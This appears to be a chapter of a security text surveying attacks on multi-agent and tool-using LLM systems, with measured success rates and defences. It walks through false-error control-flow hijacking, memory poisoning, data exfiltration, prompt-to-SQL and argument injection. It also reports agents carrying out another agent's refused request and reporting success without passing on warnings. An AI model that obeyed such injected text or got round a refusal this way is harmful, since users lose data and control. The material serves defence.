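Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, list 14 kinds of attack on systems with several agents, four of which use messages between agents. One of the four sends subtasks to the wrong agents and so belongs with attacks on the order of steps. The other three could also occur in a fixed pipeline:

| Attack | How the message misleads its reader | Success rate |
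|---|---|---|
| Response poisoning | It contains instructions that the next agent follows | 36% |
| Context crowding | It is so long that it pushes the next agent's system prompt out of the context | 28% |
| Imitation of system messages | It looks like a system message, so the next agent gives it more authority | 34% |

WithSecure's extra field is a case of response poisoning, and its name also gave the content some authority by presenting it as important new instructions. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the boundary between instruction and data in a prompt template as purely textual, which makes imitation possible. Ye and colleagues found that models recognise a user's message more by its style than by its label, which suggests that imitation could work even when the message is correctly labelled.

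Paul and Nandy tested all of these attacks. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 50 texts for each kind of attack, revising those that failed in early rounds. They counted an attempt as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. This criterion is looser than requiring an exact match with a target specification, so the rates don't show how often an attacker could set a particular argument.

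The rates are also hard to apply to current systems. Paul and Nandy ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported only the highest of the three rates. The 28 percent for context crowding may describe only Llama 3, which is the easiest to crowd because it has room for only about 8,000 tokens, far fewer than the other two. The attack also depends on the host program discarding the system prompt when the context fills up, and a developer can make the program always keep it.

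The paper describes response poisoning as an attack carried out by an agent that is already compromised. It doesn't report separately how often the attacker took over the sending agent and how often the receiving agent then followed the injected instruction. A company with a two-model pipeline would need both figures to estimate its risk.

Paul and Nandy also tested defences. When every message carried a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin, the average success rate for attacks through messages fell from 31 to 2.8 percent. They explain that injected instructions can't forge a signature. Signatures should stop an outsider from inserting a message, but an agent that has followed an injection would presumably sign its own poisoned message correctly. The record of origin might help the receiving agent in that case, though Paul and Nandy don't separate its effect from the signature's.

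Paul and Nandy report an overall attack success rate of 4.2 percent with all four of their defences in place. They say this figure is weighted across all 14 kinds of attack, but weighting their four category results that way gives 3.2 percent. The discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the result. Still, this is a short paper from a conference workshop, and its figures need replication before anyone designs a system around them.

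### Prompts written for image generators

Some chat applications use a language model to write the prompt for an image generator. The user describes a picture, the model expands the description, and the generator receives only the expanded version. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, notes that this makes image generators vulnerable to prompt injection in much the same way as language models. The target specification for such an attack contains one pair, the prompt parameter and the exact text the attacker wants in it.

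Rewriting a prompt before it reaches the next model can disrupt an attack. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes attacks that add a specially chosen string to a prompt so that the image generator draws something else. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 automatically refined users' prompts, and the researchers found that this made their attacks harder, although they show two that succeeded. The attacks depend on particular strings, which a model that rewrites prompts for readability is unlikely to preserve.

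Neither work reports how often the attacker's exact words reached the generator. *OrchJail* (2026) studies a newer kind of agent that writes the text for several image tools in turn, but it defines success by whether the final image matches the attacker's intended meaning. That test is sensible for someone who wants a particular picture, since many different prompts would produce it, but it can't show whether an attacker could dictate the prompt word for word. To measure that, researchers would have to record the text that the language model passes to the generator and compare it with the text the attacker asked for.

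## Changing which agent or tool runs next

In some systems, an orchestrator decides during the task which agent or tool runs next. The orchestrator can be a model or an ordinary program. If it is a model, text that reaches it can change its choices. Control-flow hijacking means changing which agents or tools run, and in what order.

Suppose the invoicing company replaces its fixed code with an orchestrator that can call three agents. One reads email, one compares bank details with the supplier database, and one makes payments. The checking agent would probably catch a false account number, but only if the orchestrator calls it. An attacker could therefore try to make the orchestrator treat the check as already complete.

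### Why an error message works like an instruction

The orchestrator starts with the user's request and a list of agents and their abilities. It drafts a plan, gives the first subtask to an agent and reads the reply. Depending on the reply, it moves to the next subtask, tries again or changes the plan. Magentic-One, an orchestrator in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, also keeps a written ledger to stay on task.

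*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes data, the content that agents produce, from metadata such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. The orchestrator uses the metadata to choose the next agent, but it receives both as text. When a conventional program fails to open a file, the operating system reports the failure through a separate channel that the file's contents can't affect. The orchestrator has no such channel if an agent simply passes on what it read, so a file containing the text of an error message looks much like a file that failed to open.

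A genuine error message often includes a fix, such as supplying a missing login or using a different file format. Developers want the orchestrator to apply the fix without asking the user, because otherwise every small failure would stop the work. An attacker who can write a believable error can therefore choose the fix. The harmful action looks like the next step in completing the user's task, so the attacker doesn't have to make the orchestrator abandon that task.

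Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a graph, MAS = (A, C), where A is the set of agents and C the connections between them. An action trace lists the agents' actions in order, with the output of each leading to the next. In simplified notation, a normal trace is

a₁ → … → aₖ(d) → aₖ₊₁ → … → aₘ,

where aₖ(d) is the action that processes an outside document d. The attacker supplies a document d′ that turns the trace into

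a₁ → … → aₖ(d′) → b₁ → … → bⱼ,

where the b's are actions of the attacker's choosing. A target specification fixes the arguments of one call, whereas this attack replaces the whole remainder of the trace. The definition requires the change to last until the end. An attack that ran malicious code and then let the system finish the user's task would fall outside it, though the damage would be the same. The experiments use a more practical test, which is whether the system would have run the attacker's code.

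Their simplest example starts with a text file, perhaps a saved email attachment:

1. The user asks the system to show what is in the file.
2. The orchestrator sends the request to an agent that reads files.
3. That agent returns the contents, which consist of a false permission error followed by the attacker's code. According to the error, the only way to view the file is to run it as a program.
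4. The orchestrator has another agent run the file, and the code gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

The file-reading agent returned the file's contents accurately, but the orchestrator wrongly treated them as a report on the attempt to read the file. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

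A false error can also change the arguments of a later tool call. *VIGIL* (2026) describes "error hijacking", in which a tool that should return a file instead returns a false notice about a special payment mode. The notice requires the agent to send the next payment to a particular recipient in a fixed amount.

### Results on the models of 2024

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They used three of AutoGen's orchestrators: Magentic-One and Selector, which choose the next agent during the task, and Round-Robin, which calls the agents in a preset order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

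The researchers varied the wording of the user's request and the style of the false error, and ran each configuration ten times. They modified the agent that runs code so that it recorded an attempt to run the attacker's program instead of running it. In the main web attack, a page led the system to download a malicious file and then run it. With two request wordings and three error styles, each figure below covers 60 trials:

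| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's averages for the five orchestrators range from 45 to 64 percent. Most of them don't match the unweighted means of the figures for individual models, so the individual figures are the better guide.

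Three templates for ordinary indirect injection from earlier work succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of trials. When the user asked directly for the malicious action, GPT-4o refused 72 percent of the time and never ran the code, but it ran the code in 58 to 90 percent of the web attacks. The two Gemini models never refused a direct request, so their results are less useful for judging whether the attack bypasses a model's refusals.

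Triedman and colleagues conclude that control-flow hijacking is a new kind of attack, distinct from indirect prompt injection. That seems too strong, because the attacker still plants text in content that an agent reads. In the baseline comparison, a false error worked far better than three older templates. This result is important, but a better-written ordinary injection might also have worked.

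The Round-Robin results also complicate the explanation, because attacks succeeded 60 to 100 percent of the time even though the order is preset and an attack can't change which agent comes next. The agent that runs code gets its turn anyway, so the false error only has to cause it to run the wrong code. A fixed order gives little protection when one of the agents can run any program.

The success rate also varied with how the attack was delivered. In AutoGen, a single page containing both the false error and the code succeeded in 0 to 37 percent of trials, depending on the orchestrator and model. A screenshot of the web attack succeeded in 0 to 65 percent.

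All of these models are now old. The other broad test of attacks on orchestrators, by Paul and Nandy, also used models from 2024. The attacks' highest success rates in that test were 32 percent for sending tasks to the wrong agent and 24 percent for keeping a compromised workflow from ending.

### Refused actions and lost warnings

When one agent refuses a request, other agents can still carry it out. The orchestrator receives the refusal as text, much like a report that a subtask failed, and looks for another way to finish the task. In one AutoGen run that Triedman and colleagues describe, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program, with a comment warning that it was dangerous and shouldn't be run, and a third agent ran it.

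In a CrewAI run, the system flagged the attacker's file as possibly unsafe to run and tried a harmless dummy file instead. The dummy didn't contain what the user had asked for, so the system went back to the real file and ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator without passing the warnings on. The orchestrator then told it to run the code. To enforce a refusal, the host program would have to block every agent from running that file, even if the orchestrator later instructs one to run it.

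Agents may also accept requests from other agents that they would refuse from a user. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it, even though no prompt injection was used against the model that ran it.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) provides the best evidence on lost warnings in current products. Wang and Mannby gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 180 questions about fictional facts and a set of files to search for the answers. The files included genuine records and forged corrections, which lacked a registration line and predated the records they were supposed to correct. When the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, read the files itself, it noted the missing line in all 180 runs and gave the forged answer once, compared with 75 times when it had to delegate the reading to the cheaper Claude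 Haiku 4.5.

Haiku's report mentioned the missing line in 96 of the 180 runs. Opus gave the forged answer in 22 percent of those runs (21 of 96) and 64 percent of the others (54 of 84). This is consistent with lost warnings causing errors but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't control which reports kept the warning. With another type of forgery, losing the warning made no clear difference. Letting Opus see the file was much more effective than relaying the warning.

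When the subagent was also Opus 5, the system gave no forged answers on the same test, so delegation alone wasn't the problem. Both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also resisted explicit injected instructions in the tests that included them. But a strong orchestrator can still be misled, even without delegation. One type of forgery misled Codex's orchestrator in 172 of 180 such runs. These experiments measured wrong answers, so they don't show how often a current product would run an attacker's code.

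### Trail of Bits' demonstrations

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* presents a set of demonstrations by the security company, called pajaMAS and built with Google's Agent Development Kit. The basic version reproduces the attack by Triedman and colleagues. A user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page leads the web-browsing agent to hand code to an agent that runs it. The other demonstrations vary how the attacker's text enters the system and how long it stays there:

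| Entry or weakness | What happens |
|---|---|
| A malicious tool with a reassuring name | The web agent uses the tool automatically, and the tool adds hostile text to its results when certain content appears |
| Stored memory | A page makes the web agent save a false user preference for running any code it finds, which takes effect on a later page |
| Private data in the context | After the false preference is in place, the web agent reads medical records and fills them into incomplete code, which the code agent runs to send them out |
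| A cycle between two agents | The code agent creates a web page, and the web agent visits it and saves the false preference |
| The part of a link after the "#" sign | The hostile text arrives in the user's own message, so a check that inspects only web content misses it |

In the memory attack, the page that planted the preference may be long gone by the time the system runs the code, and the orchestrator has what looks like the user's own preference. At the invoicing company, a single email could plant a false preference for skipping bank checks on one supplier, and the attacker could send the invoice a month later.

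Trail of Bits reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that these routes exist. The company mainly advises putting checks in the orchestration software, outside any model, because an attacker can manipulate an agent into giving a false report about security. The software would record where each input came from and block forbidden handovers, such as one from a web page to the agent that runs code. ControlValve, a later defence, enforces permitted sequences of agents in this way.

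### Tests on newer orchestrators

In *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants to steal private data rather than run code. An orchestrator can call one agent that queries a company database and another that sends email. The attacker can plant text in a public table but can't read the private one, and has to wait until a user with access to both asks an ordinary question. The database agent then reads the planted text, retrieves employees' social security numbers and sends the orchestrator a request to have the email agent send them to the attacker.

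Some of the planted texts present the theft as a step the system must complete before it can answer the user's question, which is the same trick as a false error. The researchers ran each of five models 3,000 times and counted an attack as successful only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks. The access control worked as designed throughout, because the user whose request triggered the query was entitled to see the data.

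*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures changes in routing more directly, on six models from 2026. The attacker already controls one subagent, perhaps an app from another company, and wants the orchestrator to involve it in tasks outside its role. A delivery agent, for example, might ask to coordinate payments and messages too. When the same attacking model made a single attempt using only its own messages, the share of later tasks in which the attack worked ranged from 32 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 73 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol.

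Forged evidence often worked much better than an unsupported claim. When Gemini 3.6 Flash played every role, the success rate rose from 16 percent with a claim alone to 99 percent with false records of earlier tasks. For all six models, a recommendation from an honest agent that the attacker had deceived succeeded more often than colluding agents refusing to work unless the request came through the attacker. A false error may therefore work partly because it is plausible, not just because it blocks progress.

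These attacks can be hard to notice because the user's task usually still gets done. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as orchestrator, attacks that relied only on the attacker's own messages lowered the task success rate by 3 percentage points. The effect can also continue after the attacker stops. In one run of 100 tasks, the attacker made its last attempt at task 63, but its share of out-of-scope tasks kept rising, to a peak of about 67 percent near task 80, because its claims were still in the system's memory. The tests used a simulated environment, and an attacker who can only send an email would first have to take over a subagent.

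### Pipeline structure and the choice of model

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, argue that vulnerability depends on how a pipeline is built and hardly at all on which model it uses. They first studied 147 recorded runs of agent systems with no attacker, and in 56 of them an agent ended its task early and skipped steps in its own plan. Agents can depart from a plan written in ordinary language unless a program checks that they follow it.

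The researchers then built a system of ten agents, including a planner, a reviewer and a final validator, and ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. They tested four attacks, each with its own definition of success:

| Attack | What counts as success | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in retrieved content | The text travels at least two steps between agents and none flags it | 0.61–0.72 |
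| Plan hijacking, through a false signal that the task is complete | The measure of plan compliance falls below 0.5 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Consensus poisoning, through false plans or review verdicts | The orchestrator accepts them without verification | 0.79–0.83 |
| Replacement of an agent by an impostor | Later agents accept and forward the impostor's output | 0.76–0.78 |

Bappy and colleagues call prompt injection the most effective attack, although it has the lowest success rates. Any ranking is doubtful because the attacks' success is judged by different criteria. The criterion for plan hijacking could also count runs in which the agents would have skipped steps anyway, as they did in many of the recordings without an attacker. Measuring the attack's effect would require subtracting the share of clean runs that also fall below 0.5, but the researchers' clean baseline is for accuracy.

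Still, the experiment shows that plan hijacking is dangerous because an orchestrator that ends the task early also skips the agents that would have checked the result. In the invoicing company, for example, a false status report could make the orchestrator pay before the bank check. Checkers that do run may not help much either. After a successful prompt injection, the system recovered the correct answer less than 10 percent of the time with every model.

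The evidence for the broader claim is weak. The researchers give the largest difference between models under prompt injection as 0.07, but their range of 0.61 to 0.72 makes it 0.11. They compare this with a difference of 0.25 between attack types, which partly reflects the different criteria. More importantly, they tested only one pipeline, so they never measured the effect of changing the structure. Their formula for the probability of success has no term for the model, but that is an assumption, since the model writes the messages that the formula treats as given. A smaller problem is that they report 1,080 attacks on 20 tasks, while their design would give 720. Thirty tasks would match both the 1,080 attacks and the 90 clean runs.

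Other experiments show large differences between models in the same system. With MetaGPT's orchestrator, the web attack by Triedman and colleagues succeeded 90 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 2 percent on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues also kept the architecture and the attacking model constant, and found rates from 32 to 73 percent. The system's structure can still set a hard limit, because no model can run an attacker's program in a system that cannot run code.

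In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two influences. They tested eight models as orchestrators in up to three harnesses, the programs that run a model's agents and tools. In each task, one of four subagents gave risky advice or pursued a harmful goal. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still followed the risky one in 72 percent of cases on average. The orchestrator also obtained the risky response nearly three times as often when the researchers swapped the labels showing which subagents belonged to its own model family.

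Within one harness, OpenCode, the rate at which the orchestrator followed contradicted advice ranged from 48.6 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol to 100 percent for Kimi-K2.6. Changing the harness had a large effect as well, but in different directions for different models:

| Model as orchestrator | OpenCode | Pi | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 77.7% | 65.3% | 48.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 83.1% | 90.9% |

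OpenClaw had the lowest rate for one model and the highest for the other. Some of these percentages may be based on few cases, since Mao and colleagues recorded a risky subagent keeping its influence after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 runs. If the pattern holds, a company can't judge an orchestrator's resistance by testing the model in a different harness, and would have to test the model and harness it intends to use together.

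## What databases, shells and browsers do with model-written input

Databases and shells act as interpreters, programs that read text and carry it out as commands. An interpreter usually does the same thing whenever it receives the same string under the same conditions, so an attacker can install the same database software and learn exactly what a string will do before sending anything. The attacker can't be certain that their text will get past the model or orchestrator, or that the model will write the intended string, but one successful attempt may be enough.

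Insecure output handling means passing a model's output to a program such as a database, shell or browser without adequate checks. The damage depends on the program's privileges as well as on the output. For example, a command to delete a table fails if the application's database account has read-only access.

### Writing a query or filling in a value

Suppose the invoicing company adds an assistant that answers employees' questions about this table:

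| Number | Supplier | Amount | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Harbour Paper | €400 | no |
| 102 | Harbour Paper | €250 | yes |
| 103 | Northgate Print | €900 | no |
| 104 | Northgate Print | €150 | yes |

An employee asks which invoices from Harbour Paper are unpaid. In one design, the model writes the whole database query:

```
SELECT number, amount FROM invoices
WHERE supplier = 'Harbour Paper' AND paid = 'no'
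```

In the other design, the developer writes the query in advance and the model supplies only the supplier's name:

```
SELECT number, amount FROM invoices
WHERE supplier = ? AND paid = 'no'
```

This is a parameterised query, and supplying the name for the question mark is called binding. The two designs respond differently when the model writes something unexpected:

| What the model writes | Invoices returned |
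|---|---|
| The whole query, as intended | 101 |
| The whole query, without the WHERE condition | 101, 102, 103, 104 |
| The bound value "Harbour Paper" | 101 |
| The bound value "Harbour Paper or any other supplier" | None |
| The bound value "Northgate Print" | 103 |

If the model writes the whole query, an attacker only needs to plant text that gets it to omit the condition limiting which rows the query returns. The attacker doesn't need the quotation marks and special characters used in ordinary SQL injection, because the model is already writing commands. The database runs the resulting query normally because it is valid.

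Binding the model's output as a query parameter prevents it from changing the structure of the query. The database treats "Harbour Paper or any other supplier" as a single supplier name and finds no match. But the model can still supply "Northgate Print", a valid name for the wrong supplier. If an employee may see only Harbour Paper's invoices, the program has to check the name against that employee's permissions.

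Binding also has practical limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so a developer who wants the model to choose a column should offer a fixed list. More importantly, prepared queries can't answer every question employees ask, because some are questions nobody foresaw. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has tools for both prepared and model-written queries. According to the release notes *github google/adk-python v1.16.0* (2025), Google added parameterised SQL to the tools for its Spanner database and extended a tool that executes SQL in BigQuery, its data warehouse. When the model has to write whole queries, an attacker can read or change only what the database account's permissions allow.

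Pedro, Castro and colleagues described prompt-to-SQL injection in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, first posted in 2023. The attack combines two older ones, using a prompt injection to make the model write the SQL query that the attacker wants.

A more recent flaw shows how much damage a valid but wrong value can do. It affected Strands Agents, an open-source agent-building toolkit maintained by Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), three of the toolkit's memory tools separated customers' data only by a namespace field, and let the model fill in that field. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) A logged-in user could write a prompt that made the model name another customer's namespace, and could then read, change or delete that customer's stored memories, or add false ones.

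A schema check would not have caught this, because another customer's namespace is also well formed. The program knows which customer has logged in, so it could have set the namespace itself. OpenAI advises against having a model fill in values the program already has. Two of the tools also had standalone versions that let the model set the database connection, so an attacker could redirect the agent's memory to a database of their own.

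### Commands, options and generated code

A shell command names a program and lists its arguments. If an application pastes model-written text into a command, an attacker can try to end the intended command and start a new one, which is called command injection. A developer can prevent this by launching the program directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell interprets the text.

That fix doesn't prevent argument injection, in which the attacker supplies a value that the intended program reads as an option. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes a flaw in a method that installs Python packages in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's code. The method checked package names against a list of forbidden patterns, then put them into a command for pip, Python's package installer. Because the list was incomplete, a crafted name could make pip fetch packages from an attacker's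 server or expose files in the sandbox.

AWS published the bulletin in June 2026. Five weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) disclosed another flaw of the same kind in the same method. This flaw might allow a logged-in user to run any command in the sandbox, and it also affected versions with the June fix. A list of forbidden patterns is safe only if it covers every dangerous option that pip accepts. The workaround AWS suggested in June is safer because it permits only package names from a fixed list.

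In both cases the attacker gains only the privileges of the sandbox, not those of the whole server. The attacker also needs an application that lets outside text determine the package name, such as an agent that installs whatever package a web page recommends.

An overlooked parameter in a tool call can have the same effect as a shell option. The web-request tool in Strands could attach a secret credential only to requests addressed to an approved host. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), the model could also choose a proxy, a server that relays the request. A web page containing injected instructions could therefore make the model send a request to an approved address through the attacker's proxy. The address would pass the check, the tool would attach the credential, and the proxy would receive it in readable form.

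The target specification for this attack has only one parameter-value pair, which sets the proxy to the attacker's server. The attacker doesn't need to know the credential, and it doesn't need to be in the model's context, because the tool adds it after the model writes the call. AWS advised anyone who had used the feature to replace their credentials, even if there were no signs of a leak.

When an application runs code that a model writes, the attacker doesn't have to turn a value into a command, because the model's whole output is already a program. One added line may be enough, and it runs with the files, network access and credentials that the environment provides. Binding doesn't help much, because the developer wants the model to determine the program's structure. The developer can still limit the environment, for example by removing its network access.

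A program can accidentally cause text to run as code. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) describes a command-line tool that imported an agent's settings into a new Python file. When the tool wrote one setting, an instruction about working with other agents, it didn't properly escape quotation marks, which means marking them so that Python treats them as ordinary text. Another user of the same AWS account could therefore write an instruction that Python would run as code. A person wrote the text in this case, but the same mistake would be dangerous with text from a model.

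Template engines, which programs use to fill in web pages or prompts, carry a similar risk because many of them evaluate expressions in the template. A model that writes the template can get its own expressions evaluated, which it usually can't do by supplying a value for a placeholder.

### Images and scripts in a chat window

Chat applications often convert a model's answer to HTML, the markup language of web pages, so that the browser can display headings, lists and images. If an attacker can influence the answer, the result depends on which elements the application allows:

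- A link takes the user to an address of the attacker's choosing, but only if the user clicks it.
- An image needs no click, because the browser requests it automatically. If the model has written private information into the image's address, the request carries that information to the attacker's server.
- A script runs inside the page and can do much of what the logged-in user can do.

Quarkslab, a security company, combined such weaknesses in a test of a customer's live system and later reproduced them in a mock medical assistant. Its testers started with an ordinary user's account and ended with an administrator's:

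1. The testers asked the chatbot to include some HTML with a script in its answer. The application passed the answer to the browser without encoding it, a step that would have made the browser show the HTML as plain text.
2. The page lacked a proper content security policy, which tells a browser which scripts it may run, so the script ran.
3. The script could read the session cookie, the piece of data that proves a user has logged in, because the developers hadn't hidden it from scripts.
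4. Each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server didn't check who was opening it. The testers could therefore send their own conversation to someone else.
5. When an administrator opened the conversation, the script ran in the administrator's browser and sent the administrator's cookie to the testers.

The testers needed the model to produce the script only once, in their own conversation, and the application let them send a large number of prompts. The script in the saved answer would then run in the browser of anyone who opened that answer, without further involvement from a model. Quarkslab reports no success rate for the injection, and it had to reproduce the attack with a different model because the original was no longer available. Neither limitation matters much here, since even a model that refused 99 times out of 100 would eventually have produced the script.

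Quarkslab mainly recommends encoding every answer as if it came from an untrusted user, which would have stopped the script at the first step. Checking who may open a conversation would have kept the script from reaching other users this way, but the testers could still have run it in their own browser.

### Data that becomes an object

Programs often save an object, such as a message with its settings, as text and rebuild it later. Saving it this way is called serialisation, and rebuilding it is called deserialisation. Deserialisation is dangerous when the text determines what kind of object the program creates, because anyone who can write the text can then choose the object.

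LangChain, the framework behind the Workout Planner application, marks its own saved objects with a reserved key, "lc". GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of LangChain's advisory, reports that two functions for saving data failed to escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data. When the application loaded that data again, LangChain treated it as one of its own objects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, mainly because it can expose secrets, which could include the keys an application uses to pay for model calls.

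The security researcher Yarden Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025). Cyata, the security company that found it, wrote that it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. According to Cyata, a prompt injection can influence some of the extra fields in a model's response, such as metadata, and many applications save these fields and load them again.

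The attack therefore works only if the reserved key ends up in a structured field, not just in the text of the model's answer, and the application saves and reloads that field. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53461 · Pypi · Langchain-Core*, an older version of LangChain's function for streaming events used the vulnerable code internally, so an application could be exposed even if its developer had never called the saving functions.

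LangChain fixed the escaping and changed some defaults. Loading an object no longer reads secrets from the environment unless the developer allows it, and LangChain blocks one kind of template that can run code. The JavaScript version had a similar flaw. GitLab notes in its advisory that attackers could influence the relevant response fields through prompt injection, but could extract secrets only under a particular setting.

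In 2026, LangChain fixed another path by which crafted data could avoid escaping. GitLab considers applications unlikely to be exposed to the main flaw in that release if they convert each incoming request to a fixed form, such as plain text, before passing it to LangChain. The reserved key travels in the same text as the data, as role tags do in a model's context, but a conventional program can escape the key reliably if its developers find every place that needs escaping.

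### Finding paths from one tool to another

Tools that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but the agent has now run code written by a stranger.

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the testing tool LLMSmith, studied flaws that let an attacker run code through an application's model. RCE stands for remote code execution. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, argue that this and similar work tests one tool call at a time and so misses flaws that involve several tools. Their own program, ChainFuzzer, works backwards from the sink:

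1. It searches the tools' source code for risky functions, such as those that run a command or query a database. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can affect what the risky function receives.
2. It looks for other tools that could supply those inputs. One tool may return a web address that another accepts, or one may write a file that another later reads.
3. A language model discards combinations that no realistic task would need.
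4. ChainFuzzer writes a user request that leads the agent through the remaining sequence of tools, and revises it until the agent follows the sequence five times in a row.
5. It places attack text in the user's request or in outside content, rewording the text if the model refuses, and checks what happens at the sink.

Wu and colleagues manually checked 200 of the proposed sequences and found that every link was correct in 183 of them. They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools in total and GPT-5.1 as the model. ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these needed more than one tool:

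| What the attacker can influence | Flaws through a user's request | Flaws through outside content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Addresses of network requests | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Database queries | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Templates | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 225 | 140 | 365 |

Network requests are dangerous because the server may be able to reach internal addresses that an outsider can't. They are also the only sink where more flaws came from outside content than from users, probably because agents often take web addresses from pages they read.

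Only the 140 flaws exploited through outside content apply when the user is the victim. The other 225 require a malicious user. Such a user is a real threat to a company that hosts an agent for the public, but less of one when someone runs the agent on their own computer, where they can already run any command.

ChainFuzzer's standard for confirming a flaw varied by the type of flaw. For shell commands, text influenced by the attacker only had to reach the function that runs commands. For code, database queries and templates, ChainFuzzer also had to observe an effect, and for network requests the address had to point to an internal or test target. The figure for shell commands is therefore the easiest to inflate. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the applications' developers confirmed any of the flaws.

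A confirmed flaw shows only that a path exists. ChainFuzzer's requests tell the agent step by step which tools to use, which ordinary users rarely do. Before revision, its requests led the agent through the intended sequence in only 27 percent of runs. Real users' requests might do so even less often, so the 365 flaws are more useful as a list of places to repair than as a measure of risk.

The model's refusals gave some protection, but not reliably. In tests on 100 confirmed flaws, the original attack text worked in 18 percent of attempts and reworded versions worked in 89 percent. These flaws had already passed ChainFuzzer's tests, so the higher rate isn't a good estimate for flaws in general. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on refusals to protect a tool that runs any command it receives.

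Wu and colleagues recommend restricting the sink, for instance by replacing a tool that runs any command with one that runs a fixed command and checks its arguments. One such change can close several paths, because the 365 flaws end in at most 199 tools and some must therefore share a sink.

### Tool calls that no model wrote

A model writes the harmful text in all of these attacks except the AWS import flaw. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of flaws they named CoreBreak, which an attacker may be able to exploit without a model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the affected software accepted data in the form of a tool call without checking that a model had produced it.

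CoreBreak is a limiting case of a chained exploit. There is no upstream model to influence, so the attacker can write the tool's name and arguments directly. System prompts and a model's training to refuse harmful requests make no difference if the model never runs. The attacker does need some other kind of access, which varies considerably between products:

| Product | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
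|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | A valid login and the ability to send requests to the agent service | Run any tool that the developer has set up for that agent |
| Google ADK, tool confirmations | The ability to change or add events in the session history | Forge a person's approval of a tool call |
| Google ADK, resumable mode | The ability to submit a user message containing a tool call, with this optional mode switched on | Run registered tools without the model |
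| Vercel's connectors for Codex and OpenCode | Code already running in a Linux sandbox, during a session that offers tools outside the sandbox | Use those tools, for example to look up secrets |

In the AWS case, the agent service could immediately run a tool call contained in the last message of a request. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) stresses that an attacker could use only the tools available to that agent, so an agent without tools was not at risk. AWS now rejects tool calls in the final message, and its customers don't need to change anything.

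Google's confirmation feature holds a sensitive tool call until a person approves it. According to *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the software did not compare the approval with the original call, or check whether the tool belonged to the agent or needed approval. Google rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, assuming the attacker needs no special privileges. That rating seems too high for an application where only the program itself can write to the session history. Google fixed both of its flaws in version 2.5.0.

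Vercel's flaws affected software that connects coding agents to tools outside their sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* covers the connector for Codex, though its description mistakenly names the OpenCode package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) covers the connector for OpenCode. Both connectors trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper program. Malicious code in the sandbox, perhaps from one of the project's dependencies, could meet that condition. The severity rating is lower, at 6.3, partly because the attacker must first get code into the sandbox.

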